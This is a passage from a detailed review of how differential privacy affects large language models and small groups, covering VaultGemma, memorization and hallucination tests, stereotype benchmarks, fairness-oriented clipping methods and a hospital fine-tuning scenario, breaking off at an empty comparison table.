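Most of the evidence so far comes from models that classify photos, X-rays or survey records. Large language models learn from trillions of words, and few developers have trained one privately from the start. The main test case is still VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) describes it as the only public language model pretrained with DP-SGD. Sinha still used it as the proof that DP works at production scale in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. No larger successor appears to have come out by early December.

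Developers can apply DP when they pretrain a model on a huge text collection, or later when they fine-tune it on a smaller one for a particular use. Private fine-tuning takes less computation and has been studied for longer. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn structured data into sentences. At ε = 6.8, larger models came closer to the score of 48.1 reached without privacy, with overlap with human-written sentences rising from 38.5 for the smallest model to 43.8 for the largest.

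Private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, so a model can still output a phone number it memorized during ordinary pretraining. This is the main argument for pretraining with differential privacy too.

### What private pretraining costs

Private training needs large batches, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation must decide how to divide it between bigger batches and a bigger model. To find the best split, McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025). They fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

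For the same amount of computation, the best private model is at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. The usual rule for a non-private model is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, while a private model with a privacy parameter ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000.

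Extra computation also stops helping after a point. If 100 million people contribute one sequence each and ε = 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations and a model size of 114 million parameters. Only more people or a larger ε can lower the loss further. A small community that trained a private model only on its own language would have fewer contributors, so it would reach its limit with less computation.

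These drawbacks remain even under a very loose privacy guarantee. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training text to model size was still closer to the best ratio at ε = 1 than to the best ratio for non-private training.

Google used these results to plan VaultGemma. It trained the model on 2,048 of its own chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a collection of 13 trillion. It took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the formula McKenna and colleagues use. The same amount of computation could train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

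The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests, as reported in *VaultGemma*. Gemma 3 1B is a Google model of the same size as VaultGemma, trained without privacy protection. The GPT-2 model is from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
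| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma, its privately trained model, trails the non-private Gemma 3 most on trivia, which depends on recalling specific facts. Some of the gap probably has causes other than privacy, because Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe. Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, is twice as large, so neither Gemma model is an exact non-private counterpart to VaultGemma.

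### What a guarantee for sequences leaves out

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences (n), so δ is slightly larger than 1/n. That is higher than usual, but with Gaussian noise it weakens the guarantee only a little. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, the fixed list of word pieces that the model reads and writes, which Google had built earlier without DP.

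Sequence boundaries have little to do with who wrote the text. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. It also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. If a 7,000-token essay fills seven sequences, the guarantee for the whole essay is ε = 14, or ε = 98 if the training mixture contains the essay seven times. The guarantee for everything one prolific blogger has written is weaker still.

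The guarantee also does not cover repeated facts. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially cannot provide a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but generally can provide one that appears in many. A home address copied onto 60 web pages could therefore still end up in the model. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) describes the same problem for a model trained on several languages. If a social security number appears in texts in each language, an attacker might obtain it but could not tell which language's text had leaked it.

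Repetition in the training data lets a model learn a small language or the history of a small town, but it also exposes people who are discussed often. A sequence-level guarantee treats both cases alike. Google says that user-level DP, which protects everything one person contributed, would be better where data can be matched to users. Such matching is possible for messages typed on a phone but hard for web pages, which often have no identifiable author.

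### Memorization with and without privacy

Language models trained without differential privacy reproduce parts of their training text. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier attack that recovered personal information from GPT-2 word for word, only by querying the model.

Google tested VaultGemma and non-private Gemma models with about a million passages from the training data. It gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether the model produced the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% of the text changed. Every non-private model showed detectable memorization, although newer ones had lower rates because of changes in design and training. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization, and a better recipe can't explain this because it used the older Gemma 2 recipe.

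A test that finds no cases in a million samples could still miss rare ones. If the samples were random, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in a million, or 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. The formal guarantee covers this remaining uncertainty for text that appears in one sequence, but users have to rely on the test for text that appears in dozens.

The test gives one overall rate per model, so it does not show whose text the non-private models memorized. Text in a little-used dialect might be harder to extract, because models most easily reproduce text that appears many times and such a dialect has few widely copied passages. However, its presence in the training data might be easier to detect, because membership inference tends to succeed on unusual examples, as it did for the atypical photos in the onion-effect experiments. It is uncertain how far those results carry over to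 large language models, because the experiments needed thousands of comparison models, which would be too expensive to train at that scale.

### Facts that appear only a few times

The best evidence on rare topics comes from a study of false statements, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote encyclopedia articles from a title alone, and a second language model split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia page.

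One study fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, with sequences of 512 tokens as the unit of privacy. The test articles date from after GPT-J's pretraining, so they could not have been in its pretraining data. The study also tested VaultGemma and four non-private models without any fine-tuning. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the checker accepted and includes two of the four non-private models.

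| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it by only 0.9 points, and at ε = 8 the score fell, possibly by chance. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, although its training data probably included them and GPT-2's could not have.

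The automatic checker often disagreed with people about whether the source supported a claim, so five graduate students also rated claims on 30 topics from the non-private model and the model trained at ε = 16. For the 15 topics on which both models had scored well, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Automatic checking also showed harm from private training, but the size of the harm differed.

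Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the probability of the next word over more candidates, including wrong ones, so a model that has not learned a fact writes something false instead of leaving a gap. Private fine-tuning made no significant difference for pretraining data that GPT-J had already learned. The harm is to what the model has to learn privately, so a developer who wants a model to know about a small community would need to check whether the public data already covers it.

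In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, and trained GPT-2 for 15 passes. Without privacy, the pretrained model recalled facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even with 60 repetitions per pass. A model trained from random parameters needed 30 repetitions per pass at ε = 1,311, which provides almost no privacy.

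These thresholds do not apply directly to other models, since they depend on the batch size and the amount of data. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2. With its noise multiplier of 0.61, a fact in k sequences can contribute at most about 0.02k times as much as the noise over the whole run. This gives a rough threshold of 50 sequences for the fact's signal to match the noise, and probably more, because the gradients of real sentences never line up perfectly. Group privacy alone would allow a model with ε = 2 to learn the fact from two or three sequences. Most of the loss on rare facts in a model like VaultGemma therefore comes from the training method, not from the definition of privacy.

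### Stereotypes

A language model can stereotype a group, for example by assuming that a nurse is a woman. It can also serve a group badly, for example by misunderstanding questions in its dialect. These harms need separate tests because private training might reduce stereotyping while making service worse.

Tenorio and colleagues tested VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B for stereotyping. In the first kind of test, they compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

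| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nine types of bias | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar cannot settle | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar can settle | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma was closest to neutral on four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken associations that a model would otherwise memorize, such as the link between certain jobs and men. Another explanation is that VaultGemma is a weaker model. On both StereoSet tests, the models that were better at telling meaningful sentences from irrelevant ones also preferred stereotypes more often, and Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three, preferred them most often. The two explanations are hard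 to separate without a non-private model of equal quality. Some differences are also small, and the 1.7-point gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 on the first test, which had about 2,100 examples, could be due to chance.

The advantage did not carry over consistently to the text the models write. In one set of prompts, the tone of VaultGemma's text about men and about women differed by 0.75 points on average, compared with 5.4 for Gemma 3. In another set, the gap was 2.4 points for VaultGemma and 0.9 for Gemma 3. VaultGemma produced less toxic text in the second set, where 3.0% of its completions about Black people were toxic, compared with 5.3% for Gemma 3 and 5.6% for Gemma 2.

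The other two kinds of test show very little because VaultGemma's accuracy was close to guessing. It was right 49% to 59% of the time when predicting incomes, where guessing gives 50%, and 31% to 36% of the time on multiple-choice questions with three options. The small gaps between groups are therefore not evidence of fairness. The differences in the income test depended more on which examples the researchers put in the prompt than on whether the model was trained privately.

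Earlier work on fine-tuning found the opposite effect. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small model with 82 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and compared what it wrote about men and about women. The gap in average toxicity scores was 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.052 and 0.087 after private fine-tuning, with the text about women being more toxic. The model's gradients were also larger for passages with many female words than for passages with many male words, and private training widened this difference. This fits the explanation that clipping removes most from the examples with the largest gradients.

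Three details weaken the conclusion that privacy amplifies bias. The toxicity gap was widest at ε = 20 and narrowest at ε = 3, but it should widen with stronger privacy (smaller ε) if noise is the cause. On a test of racial and religious stereotypes, the model favored the stereotype 60.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 57.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and between 58.2% and 60.1% after private fine-tuning, so private fine-tuning reduced the existing bias less than ordinary fine-tuning did but did not add to it. Srivastava and colleagues also trained with only 16 examples per batch and used the same learning rate for every model, which puts private training at a disadvantage.

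### Dialects, languages and minority users

Tests of how well private language models serve different groups appear to be much rarer than tests of stereotyping. For fine-tuning, the closest to such a test is *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that private training can make it harder for a model to separate positive from negative examples when only some of them concern protected groups. The effect depended on both the dataset and the privacy budget. This is a loss of accuracy on text about a group, not on text written by its members.

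Rust and Søgaard argue that privacy and equal quality across languages are compatible in theory. If a model represents a sentence and its translations identically, removing one version changes nothing, because the others carry the same content. The argument requires every training text to be translated into every other language, which is not the case in real collections, and they acknowledge that its assumptions rarely hold.

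They fine-tuned XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, on text in seven languages and tested it on seven others, including Swahili and Urdu. The tasks were labeling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. At ε = 1, they found no settings that made the model substantially better than guessing at the second task. But every training language had the same number of examples, so the experiments do not test what happens to a language with little text. They also averaged part-of-speech accuracy over the test languages, which can hide a poor result for one of them.

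Google trains models for its Gboard phone keyboard on what people type. Each phone used to compute its own update to the model, so training depended on which phones were available at the time, and the models had to be small. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted data that only approved programs can read, inside secure hardware on Google's servers. Google publishes the programs so that outsiders can inspect them. Because the server holds all the data before training starts, it can use every phone's data equally often and space out each phone's contributions, which reduces the noise needed for a given ε.

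Daly and colleagues report more accurate models with smaller privacy budgets, and data from a wider range of devices. Wider coverage could help people with slow phones or poor connections, whose typing may have been missing from the old system. It cannot remove the disadvantage of a language with few users. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is roughly proportional to ε times the number of people. If two keyboard languages have separate models and the same ε, and one has 1% as many users as the other, its signal relative to the noise is about 1% as strong. Overall accuracy could still rise if accuracy fell for that language's speakers, because they are too few to affect it much.

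The 2019 experiments with tweets and Reddit posts therefore remain among the few direct tests of how private training affects people who write differently from the majority, and both used small models. Nobody seems to have published the comparison that would answer this question for large models. It would require two models of the same size trained on the same text, one with DP and one without, each with its own tuned settings. Researchers would measure each model's loss on new text from each dialect, language and topic, and compare the differences between the models with the number of training sequences from each group. They could also use the pair to check whether the non-private model memorizes minority text more often. Google has released VaultGemma's parameters, so anyone can already run the private half of the test, but no matching non-private model is public.

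## Which methods narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

Researchers have narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by modifying or replacing DP-SGD. They have tested nearly all of these methods on small models that classify images or survey records, so the results may not carry over to language models. Most of the methods give a small group more influence on the model, which usually means that either the group's members lose some privacy or the developer has to add more noise for everyone.

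### A clipping norm for each group

Xu and colleagues designed DPSGD-F, which gives each group its own clipping norm, so that groups with many long gradients lose less to clipping. At each step, the algorithm counts the gradients in the batch that are longer than a base norm C₀. Group k then gets the norm

C_k = C₀ · (1 + (m_k/b_k) / (m/b))

Here b_k is the number of the group's examples in the batch, and m_k is the number of those whose gradient norms exceed C₀. b and m are the same counts for the whole batch. The noise has to hide the largest contribution anyone can make, so its scale is σ times the largest C_k.

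In the earlier one-parameter example, clipping the minority's gradients of −5 to a length of 1 turned the correct sum of −5 into +35. With C₀ = 1, DPSGD-F keeps the majority's norm at 1 and raises the minority's to 11, which makes the sum correct but the noise 11 times as large. A single norm of 5 for everyone would also give the correct sum, with less than half as much noise, so separate norms are worthwhile only if they also clip the larger groups' gradients.

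The digit experiments show that holding the larger groups back can help. With 500 examples of "8", ordinary DP-SGD at C = 1 lost 68.1 points of accuracy on "8" and 7.1 on "2", while DPSGD-F lost 4.3 and 4.6. DPSGD-F's largest clipping norm was close to 3, so a fair comparison is DP-SGD with C = 3, which adds about as much noise and lost 20.1 points on "8" and 2.3 on "2". Compared with that model, DPSGD-F was about 16 points more accurate on the rare digit, about 2 points less accurate on the common one, and slightly more accurate overall. On the unbalanced Dutch data, DPSGD-F cut women's loss from 24.0 points to 2.0 and men's from 8.6 to 1.7.

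Esipova and colleagues later ran DPSGD-F and found smaller gains. On digits, it reduced the loss on "8" from 57.9 points to 24.9, which left a gap of 16.4 points between the losses on "8" and "2". On celebrity photos, it made the model more accurate for people both with and without glasses, but the gap between their losses barely changed, from 6.4 points to 6.0.

DPSGD-F needs a group label for every training example. Collecting these labels creates a new risk if someone steals the data, and may be illegal. The algorithm also has to count each group's long gradients privately. Xu and colleagues did not make these counts private in their version, but argue that doing so would take only a small part of the privacy budget. That is plausible for large groups, but a batch of 256 contains only about two examples of the rare "8", and the noise in a private count that uses so little of the budget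 could easily be larger than two.

The method also protects groups unequally. Because the noise matches the largest clipping norm, people in groups with smaller norms get a stronger guarantee than the stated ε. If the rare group's norm is 3 and another group's is 1, the second group's ε is about a third as large. The rare group, which is often the easiest to detect in the training data, gets the weakest protection. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite rule in an algorithm called DP-SGD-S, which lowers the clipping norm of the groups that contribute most to the model to even out privacy risk. If a small group has both the longest gradients and the most influence, a developer can't follow both rules.

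### Why oversampling a small group is not free

When training without privacy protections, developers often help a small group by showing its examples to the model more often. Doing this in DP-SGD weakens the privacy guarantee for people in that group. If the training data contain five copies of someone's record, that person can add up to 5C to the sum of gradients, but the noise is scaled to hide only C. A guarantee of ε = 2 per record could then be as weak as ε = 10 for that person.

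A developer could instead draw the group's records into batches more often, without putting two copies of the same record in one batch. But ε grows roughly in proportion to the sampling ratio. In the training run described earlier, each batch held 1% of the data and ε was about 1.26. If the small group's members had a 5% chance of entering each batch, their ε would be about 6. The developer would have to publish that figure, since a guarantee has to hold for everyone.

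Oversampling would make the small group's signal about five times as strong relative to the noise. Raising everyone's ε fivefold by cutting the noise would have the same effect on the group, but oversampling weakens privacy only for the small group.

Giving the group's clipped gradients more weight causes the same problem. Xu and colleagues tested a version that weights each group inversely to its size and raises the noise to match the largest weight, which preserves the privacy guarantee. With 500 examples of "8" among 54,649 digits, the largest weight was about 11, so the noise rose about 11-fold. Accuracy fell 12.9 points on "8" and 19.3 on "2", and the model was less accurate overall than one trained with ordinary DP-SGD. On the balanced US income data, where men lost more accuracy than women, the weights were all about 1, so the method changed almost nothing.

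### Constraints on the training objective

Tran and colleagues add fairness constraints to the training objective and leave the clipping norm unchanged. The constraints use their formula for excessive risk and are meant to make the extra loss similar across groups. This method also needs group labels.

There is little outside evidence for this method. Esipova and colleagues could not test it on digits or photos because the published code handles only yes/no questions and does not scale to images. On the Dutch data, they found that women's gradients became much larger under this method than under the others.

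A simpler remedy works in theory when the developer fits a linear model with squared error and then adds noise to the finished parameters. The extra loss from the noise depends only on the lengths of each group's inputs, so rescaling each group's inputs to the same average length equalizes the harm. But with this fix, every prediction requires knowing the person's group.

### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

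Esipova and colleagues recommend DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which needs no group labels. They think clipping does most harm when it changes the direction of a training step, so their method scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. The factor is C/Z, where Z is a limit close to the length of the longest gradient. The few gradients that exceed Z are clipped to length C. An earlier method, DPSGD-Global, discarded those gradients, which could remove the examples that a rare group contributes.

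In the earlier two-parameter example, the gradients add up to (45, −50), and ordinary clipping changes the sum to (45, −10). Scaling with C = 1 and Z = 5, the length of the longest gradient, gives (9, −10), which points in the same direction as the original sum but is a fifth as long.

The method shortens the step but adds the same amount of noise, so dividing the gradients by 5 makes the noise five times larger relative to them. This is equivalent to ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping norm of Z and a learning rate multiplied by C/Z, except that the method also adjusts Z during training. At each step, it counts how many gradients exceed a multiple of Z, adds noise to the count, and uses the result to raise or lower Z. The count needs so little accuracy that ε stays the same to three significant digits.

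Esipova and colleagues compared the methods on digits at ε = 5.90 and on celebrity photos at ε = 2.49. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Digit "2" | Rare digit "8" | Photos without glasses | Photos with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0 | 84.3 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 74.0 |
| DPSGD-F | 89.5 | 59.3 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0 | 65.5 | 94.2 | 84.5 |

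DPSGD-Global-Adapt improved accuracy for every group in the table and helped the worse-off groups most. Its accuracy on "8" was still 18.8 points below that of the model without privacy. The comparison may overstate its advantage over ordinary DP-SGD, because the ordinary DP-SGD model used a clipping norm of 1 on both datasets. Xu and colleagues had already shown that a larger fixed norm recovers much of the lost accuracy on "8".

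Demelius and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, with many combinations of settings. With settings copied from non-private models, it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on two datasets, US income and celebrity photos. With tuned settings, it did so on the photos and the digits. It made no significant difference on the other three datasets in either case. They conclude that its advantage depends on the choice of settings, but that it rarely does harm and remains a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD. Private training had widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets, and tuning ordinary DP-SGD had failed to narrow it on two of those, the photos and the digits. The method may therefore be most useful where tuning alone is not enough, although Demelius and colleagues never tried ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping norm above 1.

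Its rule for choosing Z can also overlook a very small group. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the rule aims to leave about 10% of gradients above the threshold. If a group makes up 1% of the data, all its gradients could stay above the threshold without causing the algorithm to raise Z.

### A floor under the clipping norm

Zhao and colleagues address this weakness with bounded adaptive clipping. The clipping norm still adapts to the gradients during training, but it can't fall below a minimum that the developer sets. This method also needs no group labels. The private count used to adjust the norm weakens the privacy guarantee about as much as lowering the noise multiplier by 0.5% would.

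The floor on the clipping bound has to be high enough. In a toy problem where the true mean is 0.4, adaptive clipping estimates it as 0 without a floor, about 0.07 with a floor of 0.1, and 0.4 with a floor of 0.6.

Tests of the method used the digits with a scarce "8" and photos of clothing. The ten clothing classes are equally large, but shirts, coats and pullovers look alike. Each figure is the average of ten runs of a small network at ε = 2. Average accuracy gives each class equal weight.

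| Clipping method | Clothing: worst class | Clothing: average | Digits: worst class | Digits: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm | 47.6% | 82.8% | 67.7% | 94.1% |
| Adaptive, no floor | 35.8% | 82.3% | 71.5% | 94.2% |
| Automatic (all gradients scaled to about the same length) | 41.5% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Adaptive, tuned floor | 59.4% | 84.1% | 78.2% | 95.8% |
| Adaptive, floor of 0.1 | 51.3% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 95.1% |

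The tuned floor raised worst-class accuracy by 10 to 12 points over a fixed norm, and average accuracy rose too. The gains were less consistent with a larger network trained from scratch, where at ε = 2 the floor added 22 points for the worst digit but less than 1 for the worst clothing class. A larger privacy budget did not always help. With the small network, accuracy on the worst clothing class fell from 59.4% at ε = 2 to 54.6% at ε = 4.

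On the US and Dutch income data, the differences between the floor and a fixed norm were not statistically significant. The version without a floor also differs slightly from the method Esipova and colleagues published. Zhao and colleagues set it to leave half of the gradients above the threshold instead of a tenth, which makes the norm shrink more easily.

The floor is another setting to tune, and tuning it privately uses up privacy budget. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by including the tuning in ε. For the digits, at a total ε of 1.7, automatic clipping had a worst-class accuracy of 52.6% and the method with a floor had 40.2%, because the small budget allowed few trials. At a total ε of 2.9, the method with a floor did better, at 73.2% against 65.3%. A developer who can run only a few trials could use the fixed floor of 0.1, which kept part of the gain.

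*SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cut-off of ordinary clipping with a smooth curve (the tanh function), so a longer gradient still counts for somewhat more than a shorter one. It reports smaller differences in loss between subgroups. If the curve acts on the gradient's length with a limit of 1, lengths of 1 and 2 become 0.76 and 0.96, whereas ordinary clipping would make both 1. Lengths of 5 and 10 both become almost exactly 1, so the method can do little by itself for a group whose gradients are far above the limit.

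### Noisy votes instead of noisy gradients

PATE avoids clipping by adding noise to the votes of models trained on separate parts of the private data. These models, called teachers, vote on labels for a set of public examples, and the developer trains the released model, called the student, on those examples and the winning labels. One person's data can affect only one teacher, and therefore only one vote per example.

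A conference poster, *DP-SGD vs PATE*, compared the two methods on handwritten digits with a tenth of the usual number of "8"s, training each model five times. At ε = 0.5, 5 and 15, PATE was at least roughly twice as accurate on "8" as DP-SGD, and its results varied less between runs. PATE had no such advantage on photographed house numbers, where "8" had half as many examples as the other digits and both methods recognized it less than 5% of the time, worse than guessing at random.

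The comparison probably understates what DP-SGD can do, because DP-SGD was run with a learning rate of 0.01. In the earlier digit experiments, the model trained at that rate did far worse on the rare "8" than the one trained at 0.05.

PATE also has a problem with rare groups. Splitting 500 examples among 50 teachers leaves each with about ten. With fewer teachers, each would get more examples, but the noise could more easily change the result of the vote. In the poster's tests, accuracy on under-represented groups improved as the number of teachers rose to about ten, then levelled off and later dropped significantly. PATE needs public data similar to the private data, too. If the public examples include nobody from a small group, the student learns little about that group, however good the teachers are.

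### A separate model for each group

If groups harm each other by sharing parameters, a developer could train a separate model for each. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* tested this for software that produces artificial records resembling real ones. Separate models need group labels but use almost no extra privacy budget. Each person belongs to only one group, so the models' budgets are not added together, and the software uses only 1% of the budget to estimate group sizes.

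The researchers used about 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. They compared tables of two attributes at a time from the artificial and real records, and measured the difference as the percentage of records that would have to change for the tables to match. They also trained one classifier on artificial data and another on real data to predict income, and measured how much lower the first one's AUC was on real people. The table gives results for AIM, the most accurate generator they tested, with white men first and Black men second in each cell.

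| Measure | ε | One model for everyone | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the real records (%) | 10 | 2.0, 8.2 | 1.4, 4.4 |
| Mismatch with the real records (%) | 1 | 2.9, 8.6 | 2.6, 8.1 |
| Loss of AUC (points) | 10 | 0.8, 1.4 | 0.6, 1.2 |
| Loss of AUC (points) | 1 | 1.2, 2.0 | 1.4, 2.6 |

At ε = 10, separate models nearly halved the mismatch for Black men and made the income classifier slightly better for both groups. At ε = 1, they hardly reduced the mismatch, and the classifier got worse, especially for Black men. The same amount of noise distorts a small group's figures more than a large group's, as it does with any count.

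With most other generators, separate models made the classifier worse for Black men even when privacy was weak or absent. With one of them, MST, the classifier lost 8.0 points of AUC for Black men using a single model and 16.2 using separate ones, both without privacy protection. So a closer match in the tables doesn't mean that a model trained on the artificial data will work better for the group.

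### Do ordinary fairness methods protect small groups' privacy?

Developers can also apply standard fairness methods that don't involve differential privacy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (July 2026) tested how five of them change the risk of membership inference. The five methods reweight the training examples, add synthetic records, alter features that reveal a person's group, constrain the training, or adjust the finished model's predictions. The audit used ten versions of six datasets, plus an artificial dataset, and divided people by both group and outcome.

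Without differential privacy, none of the methods consistently lowered the risk. The constraint on training lowered it most for random forests but did poorly for single decision trees and neural networks. Adjusting the predictions brought the attack close to random guessing but reduced accuracy unpredictably. Overall accuracy stayed within about 1 to 3 points of the original, but individual subgroups gained or lost up to 33 points. The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed under every method. Whether the risk rose or fell depended on the method and the type of model, which qualifies the earlier finding that training for fairness makes disadvantaged groups easier to detect.

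Differential privacy brought the attack close to random guessing for nearly every subgroup, whichever fairness method it was combined with. It also greatly reduced accuracy, and the fairness methods did not prevent this. In one set of tests on bank marketing data, private random forests became 2 to 4 points more accurate for people with the unfavourable outcome and 35 to 40 points less accurate for those with the favourable one. Both age groups showed the same pattern, which suggests that the private model predicted the unfavourable outcome for almost everyone. Even with the fairness methods added, accuracy for people with the favourable outcome fell by 23 to 41 points.

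In some cases a subgroup lost accuracy and remained vulnerable to the attack. On the re-arrest data, white defendants with the favourable outcome lost up to 49 points of accuracy at ε = 3 and 5. The attack's success rate against them fell to near chance with only one of the five fairness methods at ε = 3, and with none at ε = 5.

The formal guarantee in these tests covers only the training step. If a developer uses someone's record before training to set the weights or to generate several synthetic records, the stated ε does not account for that influence. Simple oversampling has much the same problem.

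### The methods side by side

The effects below come from different models, datasets and values of ε, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy relative to a non-private model, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Method | Group labels needed? | Effect on the worst-off group | Cost in privacy or overall accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
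| Group-specific clipping (DPSGD-F) | Yes | Loss on the rare "8" fell from 68 to 4 (Xu and colleagues) and from 58 to 25 (Esipova and colleagues) | Noise matches the largest norm; the favoured group gets the weakest guarantee | Moderate: two teams, with smaller gains in the second test |
| Fairness constraints (Tran and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear outside the original study | Published code handles only yes/no questions and does not scale to images | Weak |
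| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | No | Loss on the rare "8" fell from 58 to 19; accuracy gap narrower on two of six datasets after tuning | Almost no extra ε | Moderate: two teams, not robust across settings |
| Bounded adaptive clipping | No | Worst image class gained 10 to 12 points over a fixed norm with a small network at ε = 2; no significant gain on income data | Almost no extra ε per run, but one more setting to tune | Moderate: one team, ten runs per result |
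| PATE | No, but needs public data | About twice the accuracy of DP-SGD on a rare handwritten digit; under 5% on house numbers | Too many teachers leave each with few rare examples | Weak: one poster |
| Oversampling | Yes | Signal grows roughly in proportion to the extra sampling | Members' ε grows at about the same rate | Follows from the privacy accounting |
| Separate models for synthetic data | Yes | At ε = 10, mismatch for Black men fell from 8.2% to 4.4%; at ε = 1, their classifier got worse | Almost no extra ε, but less data for each model | Moderate: one study, several generators |
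| Standard fairness methods combined with DP | Usually | Did not prevent losses of 23 to 41 points in the bank data | Work done before training may fall outside the stated ε | Moderate: one broad audit |

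## How can a developer weigh privacy, subgroup accuracy and memorization?

The modified training methods reduce the harm to small groups but don't remove it. A developer still has to decide which data to use, how much privacy loss to accept, and how poorly the model may perform for the people it serves worst. For example, a hospital might have 100,000 patient notes, one per patient, including 500 from people with the same rare disease. It wants to fine-tune a language model on the notes to summarize new ones and suggest which patients should see a specialist.

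### Who could be harmed, and how

A leak could reveal a rare-disease patient's diagnosis to an employer, and a missed suggestion could delay the patient's treatment. The hospital should record both harms for each group, because a safeguard against one may not reduce the other.

In its draft guidelines, NIST (2023) recommends that developers describe each harm from a leak as a pair of situations an attacker would like to tell apart, such as "this patient has the disease" and "this patient does not". The developer then checks whether the two corresponding datasets differ by one unit of privacy. If they differ by more, the guarantee does not cover that harm. NIST calls a guarantee for everything one person contributed "an excellent default" and considers the unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε.

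With one note per patient, the guarantee for a note also covers the patient. If patients had up to 30 notes each, the hospital could keep at most five per patient, but would then need five times the noise for the same ε. Free-text notes may also describe other people, such as a patient's sister who has the same inherited disease. If the sister is also a patient, two notes contain her diagnosis, and her guarantee is closer to 2ε.

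The risk also depends on who can use the model. Doctors inside the hospital see only its answers, but anyone could probe published parameters for years.

### Seven safeguards compared

The hospital can start from a model that has learned medical vocabulary from public text and use private training only for the notes. Public text can still be sensitive, since some web pages contain home addresses and diagnoses. The table compares the main safeguards for both kinds of data.

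| Safeguard | Privacy | Memorization | Accuracy for small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
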